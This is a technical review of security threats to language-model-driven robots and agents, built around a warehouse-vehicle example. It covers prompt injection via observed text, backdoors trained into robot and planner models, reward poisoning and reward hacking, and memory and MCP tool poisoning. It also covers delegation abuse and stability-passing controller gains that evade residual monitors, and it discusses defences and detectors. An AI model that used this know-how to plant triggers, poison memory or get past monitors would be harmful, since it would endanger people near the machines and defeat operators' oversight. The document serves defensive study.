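Much of the filter's success also came from a rule that blocked any message naming both of the robot's zones. This rule suits a robot whose proper orders name only one place, as all 20 harmless commands did. In a real warehouse, it would block ordinary orders such as "Take the pallet from bay 7 to bay 3."

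### Keeping orders apart from observed text

An alternative is to let the model read everything but limit what the text can change. For the warehouse vehicle, a separate program could store the destination from the operator's authenticated message and reject any plan that ends at a different bay. The planner could still use signs to choose a route. A sign for bay 7 might confuse the planner or delay the delivery, but it could not change where the vehicle unloads. The program doesn't have to recognise hostile language, so clever wording wouldn't help an attacker get past it.

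Authentication works best when the order is specific and the people with authority are known in advance. Burbano and colleagues accept that it can protect a smart speaker that obeys only members of a household, but argue that it fails on public streets and in disaster zones. Driverless cars already have trouble with road workers who direct traffic by hand or with signs, and carmakers can't register these workers in advance, even though their authority is real. In the researchers' view, the agent has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. This seems right for open streets, but it leaves the decision to a model that an attacker can try to manipulate.

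A planner that separates orders from observations can still be misled by false statements of fact. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the user's order unchanged and altered only the text that describes the scene to the planner, such as an object's location or whether a step has been completed. In the warehouse, a false entry might put pallet 14 where another pallet stands. The planner would then follow the operator's order but fetch the wrong pallet. In three simulated environments, this worked better than inserting commands, raising the rate at which planners adopted the attacker's goal by up to 89.32% and the rate at which the goal was carried out by up to 43.69%. However, the robots could not carry out every false plan.

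When several robots share a planner, each robot's observations can affect the others. Nagaraja and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with a system that put every robot's observations into a single call to GPT-4o-mini. Text inserted into one robot's observations led teammates that had not seen it to take harmful actions. Giving each robot its own call reduced the attacker's success but did not end it, perhaps because the robots still shared plans and a memory. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so a real sign would probably succeed less often. Still, in a warehouse fleet with a common planner, a sign in one aisle could change what vehicles do in all the others.

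## How can a hostile goal be trained into an agent?

A false sign for bay 7 works only while it hangs in the aisle, but an attacker with access to the training of the vehicle's model can plant the same goal in the model itself, as a backdoor. The vehicle then delivers to bay 3 as ordered until a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, makes it drive to bay 7. The trigger might be an object in view, a word in the order or the starting position of a robot arm. Attacks with adversarial patches look similar to an observer, but they exploit errors the model already makes and need no access to its training. Attackers can also poison an agent's stored memory after deployment, but clearing the memory doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's parameters.

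### How one model learns two behaviours

Robot models learn mostly from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly. Each step pairs an input x (a camera image and an instruction) with the correct action a, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss L, the mismatch between the model's action and the recorded one. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds recordings x† that contain the trigger and pairs them with actions a† that serve the attacker's goal. Training then solves

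minimise over θ: [average of L(f(x), a) over clean examples] + λ × [average of L(f(x†), a†) over triggered examples]

The first part rewards normal behaviour and the second, weighted by λ, rewards the attacker's behaviour. AttackVLA, which compares attacks on several robot models, describes this as learning two tasks jointly. The two parts need not conflict, because the trigger indicates which one applies, much as the word "left" or "right" in an instruction indicates which direction to take.

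Ordinary tests measure only the first part. Suppose the trigger is an object that appears by chance in one run in 10,000. An owner who tests the vehicle 500 times has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing the trigger at least once. An attacker can lower that chance by choosing a rarer object.

An attacker who only contributes recordings can't set λ directly. If a share ρ of the demonstrations is poisoned and training weights every demonstration equally, the second part has a weight of ρ/(1 − ρ) relative to the first. If 1% are poisoned, the clean demonstrations together count 99 times as much as the poisoned ones. A smaller share is harder for the owner to notice, but it also gives the model less chance to learn the attacker's task.

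### Four planted behaviours

The simplest behaviour to plant in an agent is failure at its task. The attack in *BadVLA* (2025) makes a robot arm fail when a trigger is in view. In simulation, where the trigger was a coloured block in the image, the backdoored OpenVLA model completed 95.0% to 96.7% of its tasks without the block and none with it. A clean model still completed at least 95% with the block in view, so the block alone did not cause the failures.

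BadVLA changes how the model internally represents a scene containing the trigger, without teaching the robot any particular wrong movement. In the clean model, the internal features of a scene with and without the trigger had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After the attack, the similarity was 0.21. The part of the model that chooses movements had learned only from normal features, so its output became incoherent with the trigger present. The arm started out normally and then drifted further off course.

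DropVLA makes the robot perform a single action, opening its gripper. The effect depends on what the robot is holding. *TMT* (2026), which presents a backdoor detector, gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife.

GoBA is a backdoor attack that makes a robot fetch a different object from the one requested. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* that earlier backdoors mostly caused failure and assumed white-box access, whereas GoBA needs only physical objects placed in the training recordings. The TMT researchers reproduced the attack on a real arm, which they told to put a carrot in a pot. With the trigger object on the table, the arm picked up a knife instead. *BEAT* plants a similar backdoor in agents that run on vision-language models. According to its abstract, objects are difficult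 triggers to implant because their appearance changes with viewing angle and lighting.

BackdoorVLA, from Li and colleagues, makes the robot carry out a long sequence of movements that the attacker chose. They tested it alongside BadVLA and DropVLA (then called TabVLA) on the same three models, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned.

| Attack | What counts as success | Simulation, average of three models | Real arm |
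|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, with a mug as trigger | The robot fails its task | 98.3% | Not tested |
| DropVLA, with a visual trigger | The gripper opens and the arm stops working on the task | 88.3% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, with an object and a phrase as triggers | The robot completes the attacker's sequence | 58.4% | 50.0% |

The percentages measure different things. BadVLA counts any failure by the robot as a successful attack, including failures that would have happened anyway, and Li and colleagues warn about this themselves. BackdoorVLA uses a much stricter test. Its success rate fell from 81.5% on a set of simple object tasks to 28.1% on a varied set of long ones. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few poisoned demonstrations to cover the variety. Using the phrase alone as the trigger succeeded in 66.7% of runs, a higher rate than using the phrase and the object together.

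The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a shift from BadVLA's random interference to precise, deterministic hijacking with DropVLA. But DropVLA's 20% success rate on the real robot arm isn't deterministic, although that arm ran a different model from the one DropVLA's developers had used.

### One poisoned demonstration in a hundred

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reported a backdoor that redirects a robot when only about 1% of its training demonstrations are poisoned. They found that older methods struggle at this level because clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones and because the parameter changes that teach the backdoor often conflict with those that teach the normal task. In ordinary mixed training, the two conflicted 68% of the time. Their method designs the trigger object to suit the model and keeps backdoor learning partly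 separate from normal-task learning until the end.

Across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered runs, compared with 15.5% for the strongest older method. Without the trigger, its success rate on normal tasks was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of clean models.

They then trained one model for a real robot arm on four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl. Each task had 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones. The trigger was an extra cup on the table, and the attacker's task was to put that cup on a plate. In 80 runs with the cup present, the arm completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed the instructed task 72 times.

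Disrupting a robot is easier than redirecting it, because there are more ways to fail at a particular task than to complete it. To move the cup, the arm has to approach it, grasp it, lift it, release it and leave it standing on the plate. If each of these five stages worked 90% of the time, the whole sequence would work only 59% of the time. In the simulator, even the older attacks nearly always made the robot approach the right object. GoBA's success rate then fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it, and BackdoorVLA's fell by 45 between release and stable placement.

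The gap between the 72 failures and the 46 runs in which the arm completed the attacker's task also reflects how unreliable the arm was. Without the trigger, the backdoored model failed 32 of 80 runs and a clean model failed 30. Many of the 72 failures would therefore have happened without an attack, whereas an arm would hardly ever put an unrequested cup on a plate by accident. The backdoored arm completed its normal tasks in 60% of runs without the trigger and the attacker's task in 57.5% of runs with it. The trigger may have changed the goal in most runs, after which the arm pursued the new goal about as well as it did its normal ones. On the longest task, it completed the attacker's task in 14 of 20 runs but the operator's task in only 6 of 20 runs without the trigger, probably because moving one cup is easier. A more capable robot might be easier to redirect, because it would carry out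 the attacker's task more reliably too.

The 1% figure can mislead because the attacker in this experiment also controlled the fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular robot. Someone who can only slip two recordings into another company's dataset has much less power. The trigger's design also mattered. In one simulated test with the same training method, the attack succeeded in 86.4% of runs with the specially designed trigger and 20.4% with an ordinary version of the object.

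Some of the attacks have worked less well in independent tests. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) tried several on SmolVLA, a much smaller robot model, using recordings from a low-cost arm. With 20% poisoning, BadVLA produced its intended effect on 82% of test frames from one dataset but only 38% from another. Two other attacks, including DropVLA, did not reliably implant a backdoor with 2% poisoning. Syeda and Elmahallawy also built a backdoor that one phrase in the instruction activates and another suppresses. With the suppressing phrase, the model behaved almost normally even though the rest of the trigger was still present. An investigator who found only part of the trigger might therefore fail to reproduce the fault.

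### Trigger words in a task planner

A language-model planner is a simpler target in one respect, because it only writes a plan and leaves the movements to other software. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Binghamton University, examines such planners in a setting where many robots share a large language model on a central server. Each robot adapts the model to its own work, such as kitchen tasks, by adding a small set of learned numbers, called a soft prompt, to its orders.

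The attacker supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to the tuning process, but has no access to the robot or the central model. The training follows the two-part objective, but the trigger is a word in the instruction instead of an object in the scene. An owner who inspected only the central model would find nothing wrong with it.

The researchers tested seven language models, each with two trigger words. The attack scored between 97.3% and 100%, and the planners scored at least 99.4% on a measure of how rarely harmful steps appeared without a trigger. The attack score gives credit for each harmful step in a plan, so it can exceed the share of harmful plans that were complete. The standard harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut a hand), so a plan missing any step loses at least a third of its score. Even at the lowest score, 97.3%, at most about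 8% of the plans could have been incomplete.

An attacker who uses several trigger words can switch to another if the owner discovers one, but using several can also expose the backdoor. When the researchers trained a planner with ten words chosen by older methods, an unrelated word in the same position set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The planner had learned to react to almost any extra word. With words chosen by the researchers' own method, the rate was at most 2.5%.

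The researchers also ran ordinary plans for six household tasks in a simulator. For each of the five models they compared, the average success rate was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. Success rates on individual tasks varied much more. One Llama model's rate fell from 91.4% to 69.9% for reading a book and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. An owner with a clean version of the planner for comparison might investigate differences this large, but a customer who buys a finished planner usually doesn't have a clean version.

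In a demonstration, the backdoored planner made a real robot arm move a toy knife to a toy hand. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but the researchers gave no success rate. The attacker needs access during training and later has to get the trigger word into an order, which can't be done if orders consist only of numbers.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence from the same group, uses a second language model to judge the written plan. It first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the scene description. It then examines the plan one step at a time and records how each step changes the surroundings.

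The record matters when the harmful steps are far apart. A robot might pour detergent into a glass, do several harmless chores, and then pour the glass into a coffee maker. Each step could look acceptable to a judge that no longer has the contents of the glass in view.

The researchers tested the judge by inserting 91 hand-written harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged plans that are harmful.

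| Judge model | Recall, whole plan | Precision, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, checking step by step did not catch more harmful plans and caused more false alarms. The models flagged harmless steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a rubbish bin. Three other models did much worse when checking the whole plan, with recall of 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7%. PROTEA raised the recall of all three substantially. The best method depends on the model used as the judge, and an owner with a strong model may do better by checking the whole plan at once.

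The test didn't use plans from MuTRAP. The judges would probably catch a plan to cut someone's hand more easily than a stolen delivery. In the test, they had the most trouble with plans that lost or threw away valuable items, such as keys and phones, because no single step is dangerous. "Take pallet 14 to bay 7" is also a safe plan, so a judge would have to compare it with the operator's original order to recognise it as an attack.

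### Poisoned rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from numerical rewards instead of demonstrations, so an attacker can change its goal by changing the rewards. Suppose the warehouse vehicle repeatedly chooses between a long, empty aisle and a short aisle where people work. The designer's reward takes both speed and safety into account, and averages 1.0 for the long aisle and 0.9 for the short one. After each trip, the vehicle updates its estimate Q of the chosen aisle's value with the reward r:

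Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The small number α sets the size of each update. After enough trips, the Q for each aisle settles near the average reward for that aisle, and the vehicle learns to prefer the long aisle. If an attacker adds 0.2 to every reward for the short aisle, its average rises to 1.1, and the vehicle learns to drive past the people.

The attacker only has to overcome the gap in reward between the two actions, here 0.1, however large the rewards are. They don't need to alter every record. Changing a share p of the short aisle's rewards by an amount c moves the average by p × c, so adding 1.5 to one record in ten raises it by 0.15, which is enough. Small changes also add up in tasks with many steps, where an extra 0.01 per step comes to 0.5 over 50 steps.

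The training charts would look good because the vehicle earns high rewards by the altered measure. A separate count of near misses, kept where the attacker can't change it, would reveal the problem. Developers can also store the raw sensor recordings and recalculate a sample of the rewards from them. Ordinary tests are more likely to expose this attack than a backdoor, because the vehicle takes the short aisle every time. But an attacker can also create a backdoor by raising the reward only when a particular object is in view.

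Reward hacking produces similar behaviour without an attacker. The agent earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. For example, if the designer rewards the vehicle for every pallet scan, it may learn to drive the same pallet past the scanner repeatedly. Signatures and access controls would not help, because nobody has tampered with the reward, so the designer has to write a better one. With reward poisoning, the designer's reward may already be good, but it has to be protected from changes.

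### Who could plant a backdoor

Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in their own models. In their threat models, three kinds of supplier have the access needed to plant one.

An attacker who supplies demonstrations has the least control over training but may be the hardest to trace, because large robot datasets combine recordings from many contributors. According to *BadVLA*, OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 real demonstrations, so poisoning 1% would take 9,700 recordings. Fine-tuning for a particular job uses far fewer demonstrations. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, 1% was two recordings per task.

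A small dataset is also easier to check. In Huang and colleagues' poisoned recordings, the instruction names one object and the arm picks up another. A person who watched all 202 recordings for a task would have a good chance of noticing the two that didn't match. DropVLA's poisoned data would be harder to spot, because the attacker changes only selected action labels, such as those for when the gripper opens.

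The publisher of a base model, the general model that others adapt, could pass a backdoor to every customer. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove it. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't penalise the attacker's behaviour, and the model loses that behaviour only as a side effect of other changes. BadVLA trained a backdoored model further on other sets of tasks, and the average attack success rate stayed between 90.6% and 97.9%. After 5,000 steps of clean training, Huang and colleagues' backdoored model completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of runs, down from 86.4%, but its success on normal tasks also fell by 5 points.

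A company that fine-tunes models for others has the most control, because it can choose the data and change the training objective. *BadVLA* and *MuTRAP* both consider this kind of attacker. A customer can ask for the training data and code and repeat the training elsewhere, although this gives up much of the saving from outsourcing. A cryptographic signature on the finished model proves who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the training was clean.

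### Detecting a backdoor while the robot runs

An owner who can't verify the training can only try to notice the backdoor when it activates. Simple filters have done poorly. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the camera images, BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA stayed at about 75%. Using a language model to screen the instructions for triggers reduced the rate only to 54.7%. Putting a protective sentence before each instruction reduced it to zero but also made the robot fail all its normal tasks.

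TMT instead monitors the internal features of the robot's model. It uses runs without a trigger to learn what those features normally look like and how they change from one layer of the network to the next. During operation, it raises an alarm if either pattern departs too far from normal. Defenders can use it without knowing the trigger or having a clean copy of the model, but they need access to the model's internals and a set of runs known to be trigger-free.

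New tasks are the hardest case because unfamiliar objects and movements also change the internal features. The researchers therefore trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, and trained another version on all the tasks for comparison. The table shows the share of triggered runs that TMT detected and the share of clean runs it falsely flagged.

| Attack | Familiar tasks: detected | Familiar tasks: false alarms | New tasks: detected | New tasks: false alarms |
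|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 100% | 1.3% | 73.6% | 0% |

Attacks that disrupt a robot's behaviour are easy to detect, but attacks that redirect it towards another goal are much harder. On new tasks, another detector, ReDiffuser, caught every BadVLA run but only 15.1% of the GoBA runs. A robot under GoBA's control picks up and carries an object competently, so there is little erratic behaviour for a detector to find.

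TMT's results on new tasks also depend on an earlier attack. The detector first has to flag a triggered run on a familiar task, which it uses to choose which pair of layers to monitor afterwards. For GoBA, the other half of the detector, which doesn't need an earlier attack, caught only 0.6% of the runs on new tasks. The 83.4% therefore doesn't measure how well TMT would detect the first attack on a newly installed robot.

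False alarms could also make the detector impractical. If a fleet made 10,000 runs and one contained the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 8.6% would give operators about 860 alarms, at most one of them real. GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT was the worst case, however. On two other robot models, TMT detected 87.7% and 83.3% of GoBA runs on new tasks, with false-alarm rates below 1%. Even a rate of 0.7% would produce about 70 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

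An alarm may also come too late. For DropVLA on new tasks, it came an average of 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared, and each decision covers a short series of movements. By then, the gripper may already have dropped what it was holding.

In a test on a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run on two new tasks without a false alarm. A much simpler detector that used only the robot's state did equally well, so the test doesn't show that TMT's added complexity is necessary. With 30 runs per task, there could easily have been no false alarms even if the true rate were a few per cent.

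Repair looks more promising once the owner has identified the trigger. The TMT paper describes a repair that uses matching scenes recorded with and without the trigger, and trains the model to take its normal action in both. Success on the instructed tasks with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and performance without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 points. This works where ordinary clean training fails because the new examples pair the trigger with the correct action, which reverses the second part of the attacker's objective. However, the owner can only use this repair if they can reproduce the trigger.

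## How can memory, tools and controller settings carry an attack into a physical process?

An attacker with no access to the training of the warehouse vehicle's model may still be able to write text that its planner will read later. Before each decision, ordinary software usually builds the language-model planner one long input from the operator's order, notes from earlier trips, site rules, tool descriptions and results, log entries and messages from other vehicles. A false line in any part of this input can change the plan, as text on a sign can.

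Some industrial designs already feed operating data to agents that control equipment. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes control agents whose software copies sensor readings and operating limits word for word into the model's input. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that read an event log and send commands to automation modules.

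An outsider can plant text in a cloud application's error log by submitting input that makes the application fail. *LogJack* (2026) points out that the application typically records that input in the log. An agent that reads the log may then mistake the text for a repair instruction. The eight models in that study worked on cloud systems with no machinery attached. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) used material closer to factory work, including equipment logs and technicians' notes, but its models only produced documents such as work orders and inspection reports.

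### Why a false entry outlasts the session

If the vehicle has stored what a false sign said, taking the sign down no longer helps. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe an agent with memory by two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M) and y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U is the input in one session, including any documents, and W selects what to add to the memory M, which then becomes M′. In a later session with input U′, R retrieves the relevant entries from M′ and the model G produces the response y. The attacker's text appears only in U, but it can affect y through M′.

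Storing the text can also make it look more trustworthy. An agent may save a line from a stranger's notice as a short note that pallet 14 goes to bay 7, without recording its source. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists other errors that a false entry could introduce in a robot, such as a wrong safety rule or a wrong idea of what a tool can do.

For the attack to work, the agent has to store the entry, retrieve it and act on it, so

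success rate = share stored × share of those retrieved × share of those used

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each factor on six models that worked as personal assistants. When the models managed their own memory, they stored between 6.5% and 97.0% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions. A separate memory manager then retrieved 94% to 98% of the stored entries when the later request was on a related topic, but only 13% to 18% when it was not. When the request was related and the entry had been retrieved, the agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests.

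*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading that last figure as the success rate of the whole attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, acted on 60% of the retrieved entries but had stored so few that the product of the rates is below 4%. Across the six models, the complete attack succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of tests with related requests. A warehouse vehicle repeats similar trips all day, so it would probably retrieve a false note about an aisle more often than an office assistant with varied work would.

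In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems on office tasks such as email, travel booking and banking. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, continue with ordinary tasks. The table gives the results, in per cent, for hostile texts they optimised against each memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored, at least in part | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs in which this happened at least once |
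|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85 | 93.37 | 44.01 | 70.97 |
| Graphiti | 100.00 | 30.61 | 9.31 | 30.11 |
| Letta | 95.70 | 72.21 | 46.26 | 50.54 |
| Mem0 | 77.42 | 71.65 | 21.02 | 39.78 |
| Memora | 98.92 | 92.81 | 29.76 | 66.67 |

Graphiti stored the text every time but seldom retrieved it, because its searches return short facts about how things are related instead of the full record. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the text in 4.3% of runs in the session when it read the text, and in 30.1% of runs in later sessions. The agent had more chances to obey in later sessions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but an owner who tested only the immediate response would have missed most of the effect.

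A large store of harmless material already in memory dilutes the attack. Yang and colleagues filled each system with about 48 earlier conversations and ran a longer mix of tasks. Letta then retrieved the attack text in 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and the agent never acted on it. With Memora, the agent still acted on it at least once in 45.2% of runs.

Deleting a false note may not be enough to clean up an agent's memory, because an agent that acts on the note may also store a record of what it did. That record can later look like a precedent. Yang and colleagues call this propagation, and they use persistence to mean that the original entry survives. In the A-MEM runs in the table, about 63% of the later tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one of these derived records.

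Some agents also turn experience into reusable skills. If the warehouse vehicle built a delivery routine from trips to bay 7, deleting the false note would leave the routine in place. *SkillJack* (2026) therefore recommends linking each skill to the records it was built from, so that an owner who finds a false record can trace what the agent made from it.

Telling the model not to store instructions from documents gives uneven protection. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, an optimised warning cut the share of false preferences and beliefs that Kimi-K2.6 stored from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted the text to the warning. Switching memory off would stop these attacks, but a robot may need its memory to be safe. In one robot-arm task from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and a person then asks it to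 put the pan in their hands.

There is much less evidence about memory attacks on agents that control machines than on office software. The review of embodied AI by Li and colleagues cites AgentPoison, a 2024 attack whose targets included a driving agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the stored material poisoned, but the attacker could write directly into the agent's knowledge base. Neither Pulipaka and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested agents that control machines, and none of the memory studies here poisoned an agent running a physical plant.

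### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A planner acts through tools, which are functions that other software provides for tasks such as looking up a map or setting a speed. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The agent's software loads these descriptions into the model's input, typically next to the developer's standing instructions (*MCP-ITP*, 2026). The model picks a tool, the server runs it, and the agent's software adds the result to the model's input.

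Someone who controls a server can therefore influence the model before it calls any tool, by putting instructions in a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed this attack, known as tool poisoning, on 6 April 2025, according to *MCPXKIT* (2025). Because the model receives all the descriptions in one input, text about one tool can change how it uses another. On the warehouse vehicle, the description of a tool that only reports the battery level could contain text about the tool that sets the speed. The battery server would not need permission to set speeds, because the planner would make that call with its own permission.

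Checking a tool only at installation is not enough, because its supplier can change it later. Hatami and colleagues mention a case from 2025 in which a malicious MCP server, after an update, secretly sent the attacker a copy of every email it processed. They recommend signed software, short-lived credentials and only the permissions needed for the job. As *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes, a server is also ordinary code, with flaws that an intruder can exploit without involving the model.

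A tool with an accurate description can still return a false result. A map service might report that a blocked aisle is clear, and the vehicle may store the report as a fact for later trips. Retrieved documents can also supply false information. *TwinGridShield* (2026) lists a poisoned operating procedure as one of four ways to attack an agent that issues commands to a power grid.

Most of the documented harm from poisoned tools is data theft. To cause physical harm, an attacker needs an agent whose tools are connected to a machine, and a tool call that the machine will accept.

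### Delegation and messages between agents

Agents can also delegate tasks to one another. The vehicle's planner might have a fleet agent reserve an aisle or a maintenance agent adjust the brakes. Hatami and colleagues warn that delegation can defeat the isolation between agents, because a compromised agent without access to a tool can use it through an agent that has access. For example, a planner corrupted by an attacker could request weaker braking from the maintenance agent. Because the maintenance agent has valid credentials, the brake system would receive a properly authorised request.

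The receiver therefore has to check more than who sent the last message. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey of robot security that the receiver must establish who made the original claim, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. In the brake example, the request would have to carry the planner's identity and limited authority through to the brake system.

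In the simulated kitchen that Nagaraja and colleagues used, whether hostile text spread between robots seemed to depend on the order in which the planner's input listed them. When they inserted the text into the observations of the robot listed first, its teammate took a harmful action in all five runs. When they inserted it into the second robot's observations, the first robot never took a harmful action. They say the model had already chosen the first robot's action before it encountered the text. But a language model processes its whole input before it writes any part of the answer, so this explanation is hard to accept, and the reason for the difference remains open.

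In a repeat of the test, separate model calls cut the spread from three of five runs to none. The researchers then reworded the text so that the harmful action appeared to help the teammate's own task. The false claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and the teammate's written reasoning in four. In one run, the teammate acted on the claim after finishing its own task. Ending an agent's session as soon as its task is complete would have prevented this.

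These are small samples from an older model in a simulator. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) describes earlier work in which hostile prompts replicated between agents through messages and memory, but in language-model systems rather than robot fleets. Only 4 of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected deal with messages between robots, which is too few to predict how far such a prompt would spread among warehouse robots.

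### The parameter channel

In some systems, an agent's output changes how a controller behaves, through a route that Eslami and Yu call the parameter channel. This channel can carry targets, such as a speed or a position in the lane, and cost weights, which set how an optimising controller trades off aims such as accuracy and energy use. It can also carry feedback gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. An attacker who changes a gain does not have to falsify any sensor reading or motor command, because the controller itself then calculates different commands from accurate readings.

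Suppose the warehouse vehicle is d metres from the centre of the aisle and the controller corrects by K times d at each step. The next offset is (1 − K)d. With K = 0.5, the offset halves at each step. With K = 1.9, the vehicle crosses the centre at each step, but the offset shrinks by a tenth. With K = 2.1, the vehicle still crosses the centre each time, and the offset grows by a tenth. The system is stable if K is between 0 and 2.

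A real vehicle has several linked quantities, such as offset, sideways speed and rate of turn. If x is the list of these quantities, the model without noise or a changing target is

xₖ₊₁ = (A − BK)xₖ

The matrix A describes how the vehicle would move without correction, B describes the effect of the commands, and K is now a matrix of gains. The eigenvalues of A − BK are the factors by which certain patterns of error are multiplied at each step, and the system is stable if every eigenvalue has a size below 1. The size of the largest is called the spectral radius. Eslami and Yu assume that the agent and the controller both check for stability this way, so their attacker uses only gains that pass the check.

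The residual test, which compares sensor readings with a model's predictions, doesn't help under their assumptions. The predictions come from a program called an observer, which sits next to the controller and receives the same command uₖ as the vehicle:

vehicle: xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

observer: x̂ₖ₊₁ = Ax̂ₖ + Buₖ + L(yₖ − Cx̂ₖ)

The sensor readings are yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ, where C describes what the sensors measure, w and v are random disturbances, and L sets how strongly the observer corrects itself. Subtracting the second line from the first removes Buₖ. The observer's error eₖ = xₖ − x̂ₖ then follows

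eₖ₊₁ = (A − LC)eₖ + wₖ − Lvₖ

The residual does not depend on the gain K. If a harmful gain makes the vehicle swerve, the observer predicts the swerve, and the residual stays as small as in normal operation.

This depends on the observer receiving the true command and on the linear model staying accurate. If the tyres slid or the steering motor reached its limit, the model would no longer be accurate and the residual might grow, though perhaps only after the vehicle had left its lane.

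### Why a stable system can still be dangerous

Stability means that errors eventually die away. It sets no limit on how large they become first. Suppose a gain produces the matrix

A − BK = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]]

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so it passes the check. After k steps, the matrix has been multiplied by itself to give

[[0.9ᵏ, 10k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹], [0, 0.9ᵏ]]

The diagonal entries shrink from the start, but the upper-right entry is 10 after one step, rises to about 38.7 after nine and ten steps, and is still about 2.9 after fifty. If the first quantity is the vehicle's offset in metres, a disturbance of 0.1 in the second quantity moves the vehicle 1 metre sideways in one step and almost 3.9 metres at the peak. In the model, the vehicle then returns smoothly to the centre of the aisle, but a real vehicle would have hit the rack.

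If the 10 were 0, the eigenvalues would be the same, but no error would ever grow. The danger comes from the link between the two quantities, and the eigenvalues don't depend on that link. Eigenvalues closer to 1 allow a higher peak. If 0.99 replaced 0.9, the upper-right entry would reach about 370. Eslami and Yu prove more generally that the stability check alone places no upper limit on the peak if the attacker can achieve gains of this kind.

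They then simulated a vehicle's steering, modelled as four linked quantities. The controller acted every 0.05 seconds, and the agent could update the gains once a second. With the normal gains, the spectral radius was 0.854 and the peak amplification (the largest factor by which any starting disturbance could grow) was 3.07. A single harmful update raised the peak amplification to 244.3, but the spectral radius rose only to 0.908, which still passed the check. The peak came one second after the change, just as the agent's next update was due.

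The figure of 244.3 measures the combined size of an offset, a sideways speed, a rate of turn and a roll angle, so it depends on the units and is not a distance. It applies to the worst possible starting disturbance. Comparing it with 3.07 is more informative than looking at it alone, because both figures come from the same model and use the same units.

In a second simulation, the attacker changed the gains slightly at every update. Each new gain passed the check until the system became unstable after 138 seconds. The spectral radius dipped at around 55 seconds, so an operator watching it might have thought the controller was recovering.

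Eslami and Yu used a linear model and no hardware. A real steering motor can turn the wheels only so far and so fast, which could reduce the peak or cause a loss of control that the model doesn't include. They also assume that the attacker knows the vehicle's model and its normal gains and can read the parameter channel. In the simulations, they replaced the normal gains with harmful ones directly, rather than tricking a language model into producing them. The study shows what a bad gain could do, but not how often poisoned memory or a poisoned tool would produce one. Getting an agent to send a particular matrix of numbers is probably harder than getting it to send a higher speed.

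### What signatures and gain monitoring can catch

An attacker could alter a gain on its way from the agent to the controller. A cryptographic signature stops this, as it does for sensor readings. The controller can also send back the gain it received so that the agent can compare it with the one it sent.

However, if poisoned memory has corrupted the agent, the agent signs the harmful gain itself. The signature is valid, the gain arrives unchanged, and both copies match. Authentication verifies only where the gain came from, so the controller also has to check what effect the gain will have.

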